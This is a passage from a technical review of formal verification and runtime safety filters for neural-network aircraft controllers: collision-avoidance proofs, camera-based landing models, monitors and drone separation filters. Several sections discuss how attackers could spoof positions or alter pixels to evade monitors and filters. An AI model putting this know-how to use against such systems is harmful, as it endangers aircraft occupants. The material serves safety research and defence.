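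The second system, HorizontalCAS, orders turns, and its proof is more fragile. The analysis fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. When the intruder flew straight and the aircraft turned at exactly the assumed rates, the proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft, more than twice the 500 ft that defines an NMAC. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly made a collision reachable. A retrained version that issued advisories more readily stayed safe when the turn rates of both aircraft could vary by 0.2° a second, but it produced more alerts. Analyzing the 74.1 million cells took 227 hours of processor time, compared with less than six hours for VerticalCAS.

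The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, partly because over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could. Even with a finer grid, an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the aircraft can chase it into a collision. A proof against the kind of hostile aircraft that Guo and colleagues simulated therefore has to limit what the intruder can do.

### Searching backwards from a collision

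Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the original 45 networks safe at all the speeds the designers had trained them for. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

Their search starts from states in which the aircraft are already within 500 ft of each other at the same altitude. It divides these into groups by position, heading, speed and latest advisory, and takes each group back in time:

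1. It runs the aircraft's motion backwards for one second under the latest advisory. With a fixed turn rate, this calculation is exact.
2. It runs the networks on these earlier states and discards every state in which they would have given a different advisory.
3. It repeats both steps from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

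The second step would normally need a solver, because each group contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the state to a grid before it entered the network, much as Christensen and colleagues did with their table, so running the network once gives its output for every state in a grid box. Rounding changes the system slightly, so whenever the search found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the networks without rounding.

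The coarsest grid had about 1.27 million groups of collisions to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision occurred with the unrounded networks.

In one example, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and still collides with the intruder. In another, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks command a turn that takes it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems can obscure this kind of failure. It compares the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system that causes some collisions can still reduce the total if it prevents many more.

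A few seconds before a third collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the angle giving its direction jumps from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A designer could avoid it by using position coordinates as inputs, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS, though they did so to get tighter bounds.

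Random simulation is a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters at the same altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in the networks' original evaluation. Each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In the converging encounters, no simulated collision involved an aircraft faster than 343 ft/s, but the backward search found a collision involving one at 964 ft/s.

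Most of the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s. A better sequence of turns could probably have avoided many of these collisions despite the difference in speed, because the intruder needs about a minute to cover 60,760 ft, and in that time the slow aircraft flies about 8,000 ft.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, in about 32 minutes on a large server. That is roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the result is of little use for drones. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft wide collision zone in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Clavière and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier forward proof, and their own method covers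 the time between decisions. The one-second gap does no harm for HorizontalCAS, because the two aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s. Between checks they can get at most about 190 ft nearer than at the nearest check, and the proof had more than 500 ft to spare.

### Why one system is safe and the other is not

The two studies reached opposite verdicts on different systems under different conditions.

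| | Julian and Kochenderfer (HorizontalCAS) | Bak and Tran (early ACAS Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 125 hidden units each | 45, with 300 hidden units each |
| Aircraft's speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 185 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Result | No collision reachable | Collisions found |

The aircraft speeds matter most. Bak and Tran reran their search on the ACAS Xu networks with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s. The search took about a minute and found no path to a collision in the rounded system. The networks thus appear to be safe in the narrow case that the earlier proof covered, even though they fail over the full range of speeds.

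All of these networks are research prototypes. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are public stand-ins for systems whose details were not available, and the ACAS Xu networks imitate an early version of the lookup table. The collisions are therefore no evidence against the table-based systems that regulators have approved. But they do show that the ten properties in the previous section establish little about safety, since the networks satisfied most of them and can still steer an aircraft into an intruder that only flies straight.

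### Which pictures a position can produce

For collision avoidance, simple geometry gives the network's inputs once the positions of the two aircraft are known. There is no such formula for a camera, because the picture of a runway from a given position also depends on light, weather, paint and whatever else is in view. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a mathematical model of the pictures that each position can produce. If the model leaves out real pictures, the proof can miss a failure. If it includes too many impossible ones, the reachable set grows until it contains a crash and the proof fails.

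#### Drawing the runway by geometry

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built the model from the geometry of a pinhole camera. They represented the runway as two straight lines, its left and right edges. A pixel is 1 if either line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry model the camera as a ReLU network whose weights come from geometry instead of training. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly because it is piecewise linear. They therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway appear in the image, so the division is done before the network starts. Deciding whether a line crosses a pixel then takes only sums and sign comparisons, which ReLU units can do. Joining this camera network to the landing controller produces one network that maps a position to a control command. A standard solver can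 then check the combined network with a handful of inputs instead of hundreds of pixels.

In the experiment, the controller adjusted the pitch of an aircraft flying at 25 m/s, using 16-by-16-pixel images. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 cubes and worked out how much the command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might break the requirement. The solver then checked whether the network stayed within that limit, taking 76 seconds per cube on average. The researchers report that the network met its requirement, but they give solver times only for 100 random cubes and the first 500, so it is unclear whether they checked the rest.

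The aircraft had to avoid only one unsafe condition, in which it is 200 m up and 800 m away along the runway's axis with a pitch angle of 1 radian (57°). The analysis covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, a total of two seconds or 50 m of flight, so it is far from a proof that the aircraft reaches the runway.

The guarantee no longer applies if the real camera image differs from the model's drawing of the runway. The model has no shadows, glare, taxiways or image noise, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry name the lack of noise as a limitation. A wrong runway width, like the one in the database on Daedalean's Florida flights, would also put the drawn lines in the wrong place.

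#### Learning to generate the pictures

A network can also learn to generate the images the camera would record. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how Sydney Katz and three co-authors did this for TaxiNet in 2022, using pictures from the X-Plane simulator to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, an image generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from the training pictures. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's offset from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers, called latents, that represent everything else that can change the picture. Katz and her co-authors then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, so that the solvers could handle it.

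The aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the centreline, starting from offsets of up to 10 m and heading errors of up to 10°. The researchers divided these starting states into 16,384 cells. In the version Akinwande and colleagues describe, the aircraft taxis for 16 seconds at 5 m/s, covering 80 m.

This kind of guarantee covers every picture that the generator can produce, and no others. The taxiing attack described earlier could therefore still succeed against a network with such a guarantee, because the generator never learned to produce pictures with calculated pixel changes. Another weakness is that the permitted range for each latent, −0.8 to 0.8, has no direct physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether it includes a low sun or a wet runway.

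Two newer approaches use a world model, a network that learns to generate the observations an environment would produce. They handle the latents in opposite ways.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latents, so each position produces exactly one picture. Training gives most weight to the pixels that affect the controller, and penalizes the model whenever the controller would act differently on the generated picture than on the real one. In a test where a car must climb a hill, this penalty cut the average deviation between the real and the modelled path from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of possible states.

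They tested the model on that task, two other standard control problems and a braking car, but not on aircraft. The proofs covered 20 steps. Compared with a GAN, the model narrowed the calculated range of safety margins by a factor of 1.9 to 69, depending on the task. Part of this precision comes from having only one picture for each position. If the same runway looks different at noon and at dusk, the model can be right about at most one of them. The braking car's path still deviated from the real one by 4.45%, only slightly less than with the GAN.

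Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but gave them physical meanings, such as lighting, so the guarantee covers a stated range of conditions that a developer can compare with the operational design domain. The proof allows the conditions to change independently at every step, 20 times a second. The sun's position cannot change that abruptly, so this assumption is pessimistic but safe.

For taxiing, they tested only how well the model reproduced new pictures. Its largest version had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for both GAN versions. Even 0.032 is similar in size to the 0.028 that was enough for the taxiing attack. A generator's errors are unlikely to line up in the most harmful direction, but an average error of this size does not rule that out.

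The proofs were for a car that has to brake before an obstacle. With an existing GAN for greyscale images, the new procedure settled all 10,000 cells of starting states in 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in 3,464. Most of these crashes were unavoidable, since the benchmark's figures show that full braking from the first moment could not prevent a crash from roughly 32% of the starting states. With a world model for colour images, the procedure had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498 after 550 hours, and most of the rest were still to be analysed.

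The colour result used a simpler distance-estimating network than the one in the original benchmark, which was too slow to verify. In ten hours, the procedure could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. But the original estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that is more accurate and one that is easier to prove safe.

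All the training and test pictures came from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee that their model matches the camera it replaces. The other learned generators also lack this guarantee. The proof is exact for the model, but only measurements on real pictures can show how well the model matches the camera.

### Estimators built to meet an error bound

Another approach guarantees the position estimate first and leaves the flight path to a separate proof. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train a network to estimate the camera's position and attitude from a black-and-white picture of a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. As in the earlier landing work, the pictures come from a geometric model of the camera.

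They test the finished estimator on a regular grid of positions and attitudes, and then limit how much worse it can be between the grid points. The error is at most

(δ + η) · (L₁ · L₂ + 1) + ε

In this bound, ε is the largest error at any grid point (elsewhere, ε is a pixel budget), and η is the grid spacing. L₁ is the maximum rate at which the picture can change as the camera moves, and L₂ is the maximum rate at which the estimate can change as the picture changes. δ is the greatest distance between two positions that produce the same picture, and the bound includes it because no estimator could tell such positions apart. For example, if δ + η is 0.05 m, L₁ · L₂ is 30 and ε is 0.2 m, the error is at most 0.05 × 31 + 0.2 = 1.75 m.

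A finer grid tightens the bound, but the number of pictures grows quickly because the camera has three position coordinates and three angles. With 20 values for each, the test needs 64 million pictures.

The proof assumes that L₁, the limit on how fast the picture changes with position, is finite. A black-and-white picture has no such limit, because each pixel flips from 0 to 1 all at once, so two positions can be arbitrarily close together and still have pictures that differ by a whole pixel. The bound therefore needs either an extra allowance for these jumps or pixels that change gradually. Santa Cruz and colleagues also estimate δ from a sample of positions, so a worse case could lie between the samples.

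The method's estimates of the camera's position relative to a traffic sign stayed within the calculated bound in tests on synthetic pictures and on real ones from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete frames. Landing would be harder because the guarantee requires the whole object to be in view, and a runway's corners leave the picture shortly before touchdown.

If such a bound held for a runway, it could greatly simplify the closed-loop proof. The proof could treat the camera as a position sensor with a known maximum error, without considering pictures. It would still have to show that the controller tolerates that error. Shoouri and colleagues found tolerances by simulation but did not prove them.

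### Adding an attacker to the proofs

Most of these proofs assume that no one has tampered with the sensor data. To account for an attacker, the verification software has to consider every false input within the attacker's perturbation budget at each step and track every action the network could take in response.

Julian and Kochenderfer tried this for HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. At 1,200 m, that is 60 m, the same as the limit for each coordinate in the drone study by Zongo and colleagues. For each cell, the solver had to find every advisory the network could give within the cell or the error margin around it. This took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever its previous advisory. Position errors could therefore keep reversing the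 turn until the aircraft collided, at least in the over-approximated system. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily in training or blocking repeated ones, which worked for pilot delay.

Unlike the training method of Zongo and colleagues, this kind of proof requires no assumption about how long an error lasts. It covers a drag-off attack as long as the total error stays within 5%, but a patient spoofer could push the error past that limit.

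The backward search could also include false positions, although Bak and Tran did not try this. It would keep an earlier state if *any* position the attacker could feed the network produced the required advisory. Suppose the attacker falsifies both aircraft's positions, so the relative position can be wrong by 120 m (394 ft) along each axis. On a 250 ft grid, the reported position could be in any of 25 squares, so the software would need up to 25 network runs instead of one. Fewer states would drop out at each step, which would probably add more computing time than the extra runs. But each path to a collision would come with a sequence of false positions that causes it, which developers could replay in a simulator.

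The vision proofs are practical largely because the solver handles few variables, and adding pixel changes would greatly increase that number. In NNLander-VeriF, the solver handles three coordinates, but it would have 259 variables if an attacker could also alter each of the 256 pixels. For TaxiNet, the number would rise from four to 132. The networks are small, so a proof may still be feasible for a single step, but errors would accumulate over the whole run. Covering an object placed beside the runway would require a different extension, in which the model renders the object correctly from every position on the approach.

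The pose estimator is the only one of the vision methods that already allows for altered pixels. If an attacker flips at most n pixels, the error bound grows by L₂ · √n, whichever pixels they are. With an L₂ of 0.2 m, 100 altered pixels add 2 m and 400 add 4 m. The bound therefore covers a small adversarial patch anywhere in the image, whatever its pattern. But when the aircraft's distance to a patch of fixed size halves, the patch covers about four times as many pixels and adds twice as much to the bound, while the allowable error shrinks.

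## Monitors and filters that act in flight

Software that runs during the flight has to handle only the current input, so it can use calculations that would take far too long in a pre-flight proof, which has to cover every possible input. A runtime monitor checks whether a network's input or output is trustworthy and raises an alarm if it is not. A safety filter changes the input or output to keep the aircraft safe.

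### Checking the shape of the runway

A runway is a rectangle of known size, so a landing system can check whether the corners its network marks could belong to that rectangle. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built such a check for a network that marks the four corners in a 224-by-224-pixel crop. For each coordinate, the network also reports a standard deviation, an estimate of how far off the coordinate is likely to be. The training loss penalizes a large error less when the reported uncertainty is large, but it also penalizes large uncertainty, so it is lowest when the two match. On validation pictures, the average error was 0.8 pixels and the typical reported uncertainty was about 1 pixel. The reported uncertainties were still slightly too small, and the researchers suggest widening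 them by about 20%.

They adapted the check from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find a faulty signal among several. For each picture, the software takes four steps:

1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the marked corners, giving uncertain corners less weight.
2. It works out where the corners would appear from that position.
3. It divides each remaining difference by the reported uncertainty, squares the result and adds up all eight.
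4. It rejects the picture if the total exceeds a threshold.

Eight coordinates minus six unknowns leave two degrees of freedom. If the reported uncertainties are right, the chance that a good picture exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 pictures. An airliner approaching from 6,000 m at 70 m/s would take about 514 pictures at Daedalean's rate of six a second, so about 40% of approaches would have at least one false alarm if errors in successive pictures were independent. Doubling the threshold to 27.6 reduces the rate to one in a million pictures and increases the smallest difference that triggers an alarm by only 41%. These rates assume that rare, large errors follow the same bell curve as ordinary ones, and the study's 1,261 validation pictures are too few to confirm that.

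The check works well when the network badly misplaces one part of the runway. In one picture, the network placed the far end 184 m too close, and no aircraft position could fit all four corners. When Valentin and colleagues introduced an error of this size throughout the validation set, the totals were clearly separate from those of normal pictures.

However, the check misses errors that move all the corners as a real change of viewpoint would. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as errors in different corners become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated ones. Marking eight points on the runway instead of four would help detect other errors, but not these. The check would also pass corners marked on a neighbouring runway of the same size.

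An attacker might also be able to exploit the reported uncertainties. If altered pixels doubled all of them, a total of 40 would fall to 10, below the threshold of 13.8. The study tested no attacks, so it is unknown how easy this would be.

### Adding a margin around the runway

The corner network can work only if the crop it receives contains the whole runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, found that the boxes predicted by ordinary detectors rarely contain all of it. Two detectors had an average precision of 97% and 98% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by half, but only about 1% when the box also had to contain the whole runway.

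Conformal prediction enlarges the predicted box by a margin with a statistical guarantee. The software measures how far the runway sticks out of the box on each side in calibration pictures with known answers. Zouzou and colleagues wanted at least 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway. They divided the permitted 30% failure rate equally among the four sides, so each margin had to be wide enough for 92.5% of the calibration pictures. The boxes became 11 to 16% larger in linear size, and 74 to 77% of them contained the whole runway. This exceeded the target, probably because a box that is too small often fails on several sides at once.

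A landing system would need a far higher target than 70%. With a target of 99.9%, each side could fail in only 0.025% of cases, which requires at least 3,999 calibration pictures. The margins would then have to cover nearly the worst errors in those pictures, and wider margins make the crop larger, which leaves fewer pixels for the runway after resizing.

The guarantee holds on average over pictures like those used for calibration. It doesn't cover a runway that the detector misses, or weather that the calibration pictures leave out. Under attack, past errors are also no longer a reliable guide to future ones, and because the method never raises an alarm, a margin that was too small would go unnoticed. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants of conformal prediction designed for attacks but did not use or test them.

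### How well monitors find errors

The next question is whether a monitor can recognise the pictures that a runway detector gets wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a small runway detector:

- The operating-limits monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the picture if they are outside the operational design domain.
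- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges, and rejects pictures that are extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The internal monitor compares values in the network's last layer with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures from LARD. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them under a strict standard that required 70% overlap. The percentages in the table are shares of all pictures, and the last column shows the errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random.

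| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but mostly because they rejected 41% of all pictures. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the pictures they accepted. Only the internal monitor was much better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

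They then degraded the pictures with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The image monitor caught nearly all the errors in noisy pictures, but only by rejecting almost every noisy picture. At the lowest noise level, the detector was still right on 68% of the pictures. Rejecting so many may be acceptable if such noise is rare in flight. A blur resembling frosted glass was harder to detect. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the image monitor caught errors in only 6.0%. Adding the internal monitor raised this to 11.2%. With strong random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures, and the internal monitor caught errors in only 4.7%.

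Dario and colleagues name adversarial attacks as a threat the internal monitor should address, but tested none. Random noise is a poor substitute for them, as the taxiing tests described earlier showed.

### Looking for runway features inside the network

A monitor can also check whether the network has found the features it needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that divides each crop into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Single numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so the researchers looked for patterns that recur across many patches. They found 512, and eight of these are enough to describe any one patch closely.

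Some patterns respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite service. To separate them, the researchers compared how often each pattern appeared in pictures from four sources. They classed the half whose rates varied least across the sources as "contentful" and the rest as stylistic. Contentful patterns received about 82% of the total weight in the part of the network that outputs the corner positions.

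The monitor scores a picture by the patterns present in it. Valentin and colleagues tested it on crops that contained a runway and crops from the same pictures that contained none of the runway's corners. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor scored the runway crop higher in about 96% of random pairs of one crop from each group. The researchers selected the 34 patterns automatically, and 78% of them were meaningful.

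This test shows that the monitor can tell whether the crop contains a runway. It doesn't show whether the monitor can tell if the corners are in the right place, which is harder. A version of the network trained from scratch gave almost the same weight to contentful patterns (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, so using the right features does not guarantee accuracy. The classification can also be wrong if all four sources share something irrelevant, such as clear skies.

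In this monitor, a pattern can only raise the score. This makes the score easy to interpret, but the monitor would accept a picture of something else if an attacker made enough runway patterns appear in it. Valentin and colleagues did not test this attack either.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

An attacker who knows the monitor can include it in the calculation. Instead of maximising only the position error, PGD would maximise

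position error − c · alarm score

where c sets how much importance the attack gives to avoiding an alarm. Against the geometric check, this would favour shifting all four corners together. Using several monitors makes the attacker's task harder, since one picture has to satisfy all of them, but none of the four landing studies measured how much harder.

The closest test comes from spaceflight. *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for attacks on a network that guides one spacecraft towards another. The detector calculates how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the network's nine outputs. A second network then classifies these contributions as normal or abnormal. The detector was right 99.21% of the time in simulation and 96.29% on laboratory pictures. But the researchers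 trained and tested it on the same one-step gradient-sign attack, which was not designed to evade detection.

Even at 99.21% accuracy, the detector would raise many false alarms. If it misjudges normal and attacked pictures equally often, it would raise one about every 21 seconds with a camera taking six pictures a second. Because attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by responding only after several alarms in a row. The spacecraft simulations suggest that there is sometimes time to wait. With a budget ε of 0.05, five attacked pictures in a row never made the spacecraft miss its target position, but 20 did whenever the attack began within 50 m. Waiting helps less if false alarms come in runs, as the correlated errors in the Daedalean flights suggest they probably do for landing cameras.

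### Overriding the controls in GUARDIAN

A monitor that rejects a picture leaves the aircraft without a position estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use the suspect picture instead, and calculate every position that it could represent. Their filter assumes that an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε. At every step it does the following:

1. It bounds the outputs that the network could give for any original picture within ε of the one received, using linear bounds of the kind described earlier. It then adds the network's known maximum error without an attack. The result is a set of states that includes the true one.
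2. It checks the proposed control command for every state in the set. If the aircraft could still stay safe afterwards from all of them, the command goes through.
3. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the one that gives the best result in the worst case.

The check relies on a table that engineers calculate before the flight with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For each state, the table gives a value V, the smallest safety margin that the aircraft will ever have if it always uses the best controls and disturbances such as wind are always as bad as possible. If V is zero or more, some sequence of commands keeps the aircraft safe. The filter calculates

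Φ(u) = the minimum of V(next state after command u), over all possible states and disturbances

The filter accepts u if Φ(u) is at least zero. For example, suppose the aircraft could be anywhere from 5 to 9.5 m left of the centreline, and the runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline. The controller has received a false estimate and commands a left turn. The aircraft could recover from that turn if it started at 5 m but not at 9.5 m, so the filter commands a right turn instead.

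Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway under a PGD attack (ε = 0.021) that steered the unfiltered aircraft off it. Each step took about 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, well within the 0.1 seconds between decisions. They also simulated 100,000 other paths that fitted the same pictures, and the aircraft stayed on the runway in all of them.

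For a few metres of travel, the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, so no command was safe from every position in the set. The guarantee still held because the filter commanded a full right turn, the best command for every position near the left edge, including the true one. This reasoning requires one direction of control to suit every at-risk state. When the aircraft could be near either edge, a right turn would take it off the runway if it were near the right one. The researchers state that software has to check this requirement during the flight.

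The guarantee rests on several other assumptions:

- The attacker stays within a known ε. An adversarial patch changes a few pixels by much more, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.
- The network's error without an attack never exceeds a known limit. For a real camera, engineers would have to establish this limit for glare, wet runways and everything else in the operational design domain.
- The system has few state variables. With 100 grid values for each, a table for the taxiing aircraft's three variables would have a million entries. A landing aircraft has at least six, which would take a trillion.
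- The bounds are tight. The taxiing pictures have only 8 by 16 pixels, and with more pixels and a larger network the set of possible states may become too wide to be useful.

Control barrier functions are a common alternative that needs no such table. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then accepts a command only if

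h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

With γ at 0.2, a margin of 100 may fall no lower than 80 in one step, so it can shrink towards zero without passing it. In a simple problem with one state variable, Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three versions of this method that allow for measurement errors. One version kept the system equally far from both ends of its safe range, although the sensor was much easier to mislead near one end. GUARDIAN was cautious only near that end, because it calculated the possible error for each measurement. Under a larger attack, two of the three versions no longer guaranteed that the system would stay within the original limits, and the calculation failed for the third. The comparison helps show the effect of fixed error margins, but a problem with one variable is much simpler than flying an aircraft.

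### Correcting positions or overriding actions

A filter for drone traffic can correct the positions that go into the network or override the action that comes out. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, by Zongo and Wei, compares the two approaches in a simulation with about 65 drones per episode. As in the earlier study by Zongo and colleagues, the network controls only speed, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a pass within 100 m.

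Here, however, R is the intensity of the error, not the probability that an observation is false:

reported state = (1 − R) · true state + R · false state

The false state may differ from the true one by up to 60 m in each position coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. The filter doesn't know R, so the designer chooses a maximum, Rmax. With Rmax at 0.7, each drone's position could be wrong by up to 42 m (0.7 × 60 m) in each coordinate. Both filters therefore start by shifting the two drones' observed positions 42 m towards each other and adjusting their observed speeds so that they close faster.

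Suppose two drones on the same straight route are 180 m apart, but the reported distance is 240 m. The 84 m correction lowers this to 156 m. The toy drone described earlier slows for a neighbour within 200 m, so the correction makes it slow down when it would otherwise have held its speed, without any change to its network.

The action filter leaves the network's input alone. It applies a control barrier function to the corrected traffic, with

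h = distance² − 100² − 5 · distance · closing speed

for drones that are directly approaching each other. If the follower is closing at 10 m/s from a corrected 156 m, h is 24,336 − 10,000 − 7,800 = 6,536. With γ at 0.2, the next value must be at least 5,229. Holding speed would reduce it to 4,016, so the filter rules that out. Slowing down by 2.57 m/s gives about 6,550, so the filter makes the drone slow down. In this simple encounter, both filters have the same effect.

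In the full simulation, correcting the observations reduced the average number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode from 0.24 to 0.02, while overriding the actions made almost no difference. The table gives results for the corrected observations at Rmax = 0.7.

| Error intensity R | NMACs per episode without the filter | With corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
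| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier function evaluates one second of flight using only distance and closing speed, while the network has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds and among several drones. For example, a filter that slows both drones as they approach a crossing can make them arrive at the same time, as false alarms can. Correcting the observations lets the network carry out its own sequence of actions, based on a more cautious estimate of the traffic.

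The sensitivity tests support this explanation. The factor of 5 in the formula for h sets the weight of the closing speed. Increasing this factor to 20 made the filter intervene in encounters that the network would have resolved, and the drones then had more NMACs than with no filter. The same change made almost no difference when the filter corrected observations instead.

#### The formal guarantee

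Only the action filter offers a formal guarantee. If h starts positive and the filter can always find an action that satisfies the inequality, h stays positive whatever the network outputs. Correcting the observations can't guarantee this, because the network may respond badly to the corrected traffic. Zongo and Wei suggest that regulators who require a proof might therefore prefer action filtering despite its weaker results.

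The guarantee would be a poor reason to choose this filter. An action that satisfied the inequality was almost always available, so the guarantee should have prevented nearly all near mid-air collisions (NMACs) whenever the real error was within the assumed limit. The simulated drones had about as many NMACs with the filter as without it, which suggests that its assumptions often failed. One likely reason is that the filter predicts the effect of its own drone's change of speed but assumes that the neighbour keeps its speed, while in the simulation every drone can change speed each second.

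#### The cost when signals are clean

When the signals were accurate, correcting the observations raised NMACs from two to eight over 100 episodes. This increase could be chance, but NMACs also rose when Rmax was 1. The filter makes every neighbour appear closer than it is, so aircraft can slow needlessly and create new conflicts.

Compared with no filter, a filter that is always on adds 0.06 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode when signals are clean and prevents 0.17 when R is 0.25. On these figures, it reduces the total only if signals are degraded in more than about a quarter of episodes. Switching it on only during interference would avoid the extra NMACs when signals are clean, but the drone would need a reliable way to detect interference. The researchers did not measure delays, though they expect longer flights.

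The printed formula may cause some false alarms of its own. It shifts each coordinate by the full 84 m even when the drones are closer than that in that direction, so they can appear to swap places. A neighbour 50 m ahead and 150 m to the right would appear 34 m behind and 66 m to the right, and the network might then speed up when it should slow down. The study doesn't mention a safeguard against this.

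An attacker who knew about the filter could exploit it by making neighbours look closer. The simulated adversary always makes them look farther away, which is the error the filter corrects. If a spoofer made a neighbour 300 m away appear 84 m closer, at 216 m, the filter would subtract another 84 m and give the network a distance of 132 m. The filter also fails if the error exceeds its limit, as it would in a slow drag-off attack. Setting Rmax at 0.1 gave little protection once R reached 0.25.

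### Voting on varied inputs

A filter can also vary the input at random and check whether the network's decision changes. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, tested this on a network that controls the speed of airliners. At each decision, the software makes five copies of the traffic data and randomly changes every number in each copy by up to a tenth of its range. It then runs the network on each copy and uses the most common action. This accounts for uncertainty in the data. To account for uncertainty in the network itself, the software also uses dropout, which runs the network several times with about a fifth of the units in some layers switched off at random.

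The researchers trained the network on one simple layout of routes and tested it on three more complex ones. The table gives the average number of aircraft that crossed the airspace without a conflict (coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft).

| Layout | No added module | Varied inputs | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
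| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Both techniques improved performance in unfamiliar airspace without any retraining. Varied inputs alone did slightly better than the two techniques combined on every layout.

These tests did not include false positions, and voting is poorly suited to them. If the reported distance is 240 m instead of 180 m, five copies that vary by up to 20 m all lie between 220 and 260 m. The toy drone would hold its speed in all five cases, so the vote would be unanimous. Voting helps when small random errors push a decision back and forth across a boundary, but not when all the copies contain the same large error.

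### Switching to a simpler backup

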